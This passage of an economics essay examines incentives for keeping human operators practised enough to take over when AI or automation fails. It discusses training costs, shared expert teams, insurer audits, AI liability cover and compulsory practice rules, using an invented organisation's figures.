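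In the invented organisation, the refresher costs $5,000 per operator and has an expected benefit of $10,000. If the skill were equally useful elsewhere, other employers would offer trained operators up to $10,000 more a year. Becker's argument implies that operators would then be willing to pay the $5,000 themselves. But an operator's time for the training day costs only $1,200, so cutting that day's pay could not cover the $5,000. The organisation would have to spread the deduction over later months, and operators could leave before they had paid in full.

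Becker's solution also fails to correct for outside losses, because wages reflect what a skill is worth to employers. If every employer bore only 30 percent of the loss, none would pay trained operators more than $3,000 extra. Operators would not give up $5,000 to earn $3,000, even though the training prevents $10,000 of expected loss.

Employers have more reason to pay for knowledge that is useful only in their own plant, such as how a particular process behaves when its instruments fail. They may pay for general skills if training raises wages by less than it raises output. Acemoglu and Pischke showed in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* that this can happen when imperfections in the labour market compress differences in pay. Becker's argument that employers will not pay for general training is therefore strongest for widely used skills in competitive markets,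 and weaker where operators have few other employers to choose from.

Singh and colleagues found that workers' ability to change jobs can also strengthen a firm's incentive to train them. They modelled two identical firms that pay the same wage for the same skill and so compete for workers partly through the skill a job builds. If workers give this little weight when choosing a job, each firm gives them less practice than a firm whose workers cannot leave, as Becker's argument suggests. If workers respond strongly to it, a firm may offer practice to attract them even when it expects no later benefit from having them as a fallback.

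Letting workers change employers can also shift practice from the least skilled workers to the most skilled of those who are still worse than the AI. When workers cannot leave, a firm trains the least skilled most. A firm competing for staff prefers to train workers close to the AI's level, because it loses less output when they do the work themselves. These workers also gain more from extra skill, since wages in the model rise faster at higher skill levels.

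This reversal holds under the model's assumptions about wages and skill, but nobody has yet tested it with data on workers who change jobs. It also does not guarantee a good takeover reserve, because practice that helps someone get a better job may differ from practice for a rare failure, especially if other employers do not value the ability to handle one.

### Relying on experts that others train

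If skilled workers can easily change employers, a firm can save money by letting its competitors train them. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, one firm gives workers full practice while an identical firm gives them none. Workers then choose again between the two firms, and a worker's skill is worth the same to either firm, regardless of which one provided the practice. The firm that trained nobody earns 7.732 per worker, and the other earns 7.465. The example shows that free-riding can be profitable, but not how common it is. It assumes an AI that fails 72 percent of the time in the first period and 48 percent in the second. It also has another equilibrium, in which both firms behave alike.

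Organisations that share a team of experts face a similar temptation. Suppose ten organisations each have a failure rate of 0.0025 a year and would lose $500 million in a failure. A reserve would be worth $0.5 million a year to each, too little to justify a $2 million team of its own. One shared team that could reach any of them in time would be worth $5 million in total and cost each of them $0.2 million. But any one of them could save its $0.2 million by refusing to pay, if it expected the others to keep the team and help it in an emergency.

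A compulsory levy would solve this by making everyone contribute. *Beyond Becker* (1999) recounts that economists before Becker were already recommending government subsidies for on-the-job training. Becker weakened the general case for these subsidies by arguing that workers have a reason to pay for skills that raise their wages. His argument applies less to a shared emergency team, which mainly benefits the organisations that might need it and the people they could harm.

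The value of a shared team depends heavily on whether its members fail separately. At these failure rates, two separate emergencies would rarely overlap, so one team is enough. If a faulty software update disables all ten organisations at once, the team can help only one. Let s be the share of each organisation's failures that happen in such common events. Then:

yearly value of one team = $5m × (1 − s) + $0.5m × s

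If half of failures are common, the team is worth $2.75 million and still covers its $2 million cost, but it no longer does so if more than two-thirds are common. With half of failures common, a second team would save one more organisation in each common event, which is worth only $0.25 million a year. Although the pool is too small for the worst event, enlarging it would cost more than it saves.

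A levy could fund a shared team of experts that seems adequate for years but cannot help most members when their systems fail on the same day. Members might also do less to keep their own staff able to take over because they expect outside help. Charging riskier members more would reduce this neglect, but the administrator would have to estimate failure rates that even the members do not know. A levy is most suitable when failures last long enough for experts to travel, members use different suppliers, and someone tests whether the team can work on each member's system.

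### Insurers that inspect readiness

An insurer that checks whether operators have kept up their skills could help with losses that fall on people outside the organisation, and show customers which organisations are ready to take over from automation. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms that use AI, such as radiology or audit practices. Their clients cannot tell from a well-written report whether anyone at the firm could have caught the AI's mistakes. The firm therefore promises compensation if an AI error gets past its staff and the client can prove it. A firm with practised staff pays out less often, so the promise costs it less, and a large enough promise can distinguish it from a firm whose staff have lost their skill.

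The promise is credible only up to the amount the client could collect, so insurance can make a larger promise credible. But insurance can also reduce the difference in cost between practised and unpractised firms, which is what makes the promise informative. Suppose a practised firm has a 2 percent chance of having to pay and an unpractised one has a 10 percent chance. If each promises $1 million from its own funds, the expected costs are $20,000 and $100,000, a difference of $80,000. Now suppose an insurer covers 90 percent of a $10 million promise and charges both firms the same premium. Each firm still pays $1 million of any claim itself, so the difference is again $80,000. The larger promise gives clients more compensation but doesn't make it easier to tell the firms apart. If the insurer always discovered which firm was practised and charged each firm the expected loss on the insured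 share, the difference would be $800,000.

Bauer's general result is that the range of job values over which one promise can identify practised firms is at most proportional to:

**W + a × q × K**

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's capital, q is the probability that an audit reveals whether the staff are practised, and a is the premium divided by the expected claims. Without an audit, q is zero and the insurer's capital drops out. In Bauer's illustrative scenario, with W at 1.2, K at 1.8 and a at 1.25, the expression rises from 1.2 without audits to 3.45 with perfect ones. More capital without audits can still move this range towards larger jobs, if the insurer charges practised firms an average premium that covers the unpractised ones too.

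The main weakness is that an insurer deciding alone would not audit. If it charges everyone an average premium, it makes extra profit from practised firms and would have to give them a discount after an audit. If its premium already reflects practised firms, an audit changes nothing for it. Either way, the audit costs money, while much of the benefit goes to firms and their clients. Bauer suggests disclosure or documentation standards that would let firms buy a specified level of inspection from their insurer.

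Even then, the best amount of inspection could be small. In Bauer's scenario, the best value of q is 0.065 for the firm and insurer together and 0.08 when clients' benefits count too. At 0.08, the range is only about 15 percent wider than with no audits. Publishing more of what auditors find can also make the firm's promise redundant, because clients can rely on the audit instead. That would be a problem for this form of guarantee but not necessarily for the reserve, since clients would still know which firms had a reserve.

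These results are theoretical, and Bauer states that the scenario values are not estimates. The model shows when firms could use such promises to reveal their skill, but in some cases it also allows an outcome in which no firm makes one. Bauer also notes that no study has measured how people's rate of catching errors changes with how much they keep practicing. Bauer is affiliated with Aegis Compliance and Strategies, a consultancy in Estonia, and compliance consultancies could gain work if insurers demanded more audits.

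The invented organisation could afford an inspection, since the seeded-fault trial described earlier would cost about $50,000 and a yearly refresher reduces the expected loss by $4 million. An insurer would learn more from such a trial than from a questionnaire, as long as the organisation could not choose which operators took part or coach them on the faults.

### AI liability insurance in 2026

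According to Bauer, insurers began offering dedicated AI liability cover during 2025 and 2026, with eight-figure limits for each organisation, while general liability policies began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Bauer attributes the exclusions to Verisk's ISO, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers.

Neither change necessarily rewards a human fallback. Bauer describes the limits and exclusions but cites no policy term that requires trained people to be ready or lowers the premium if they are. According to Bauer, no professional-indemnity policy yet discloses how closely the insurer inspects its customer and prices this separately. Individual policies may still have conditions about human review. A buyer should check whether those conditions cover unaided work after a failure or only approval of the AI's output while it is running, and whether the insurer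 tests people or only asks about training.

An exclusion could even strengthen the incentive to keep a reserve. An organisation with enough assets would bear losses its insurer used to cover, so practice would save it more money. If the organisation has few assets, the exclusion might mainly reduce victims' compensation. Dedicated cover would also leave much of a disaster uninsured, since any eight-figure limit is less than a fifth of the invented organisation's $500 million loss.

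Bauer warns that an insurer's audit might miss the same errors as the insured firm if both rely on the same AI models, and that no current policy form includes a question about this.

### The case for and against compulsory practice

A regulator could bypass these incentives by requiring practice, which works even when an organisation has few assets, bears little of the loss or fears that trained staff will leave. If the invented organisation bears 30 percent of the loss, compulsory yearly rounds cost it $0.8 million a year and benefit everyone else by $2.8 million. The FAA's stall and upset rule is a real example, although its favourable result was a forecast.

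Specifying what people must be able to do is difficult. The EU's AI Act provides for competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how they should stay competent while AI does the routine work. A rule that only counts training hours is easier to enforce but may preserve training that does little to keep people competent. For example, a refresher that drilled only the manual procedure would satisfy the rule but cost more than it was worth. Gan and Gan propose a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set that minimum according to how many errors people need to catch.

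Compulsory practice can also protect jobs that no longer improve safety. Operators, unions, training companies and simulator manufacturers may gain from it, and they often know more about the work than the regulator does. Their arguments may still be right, but their interest is a reason to ask for evidence that practised people recover from more failures, and to review the rule when the automation changes.

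A uniform rule can be expensive even if every course is good. Suppose it covers ten plants, one with 0.02 failures a year and nine with 0.002. Yearly rounds gain a net $2 million at the first plant and lose a net $1.6 million at each of the others, so the rule loses $12.4 million a year overall. Exempting the safer plants would avoid this loss, but the regulator would need a reliable way to identify them.

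Spending the same money on better automation might also prevent more harm. In the invented case, a yearly refresher prevents 0.008 losses a year, worth $4 million. With unpractised staff, who recover from 5 percent of failures, an upgrade that halved the failure rate would prevent 0.0095 losses a year, worth $4.75 million. If the two cost the same, the upgrade is better if it removes more than 42 percent of failures. Gan and Gan also acknowledge that a second checker or a safe way to suspend the service can bring the required human reserve close to zero.

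However, leaving the choice to the organisation would not solve the problem of losses that fall on outsiders. Bearing only 30 percent of the loss, it would value the upgrade at $1.4 million and might buy neither the upgrade nor the refresher if each cost $2 million. A regulator could set a maximum level of risk and let organisations decide how to meet it. This would avoid preserving human work for its own sake, but the reliability of automation is harder to check than the readiness of operators. The invented organisation can test its operators in a single trial, but it would need centuries of its own operating records to confirm that the failure rate is low enough.
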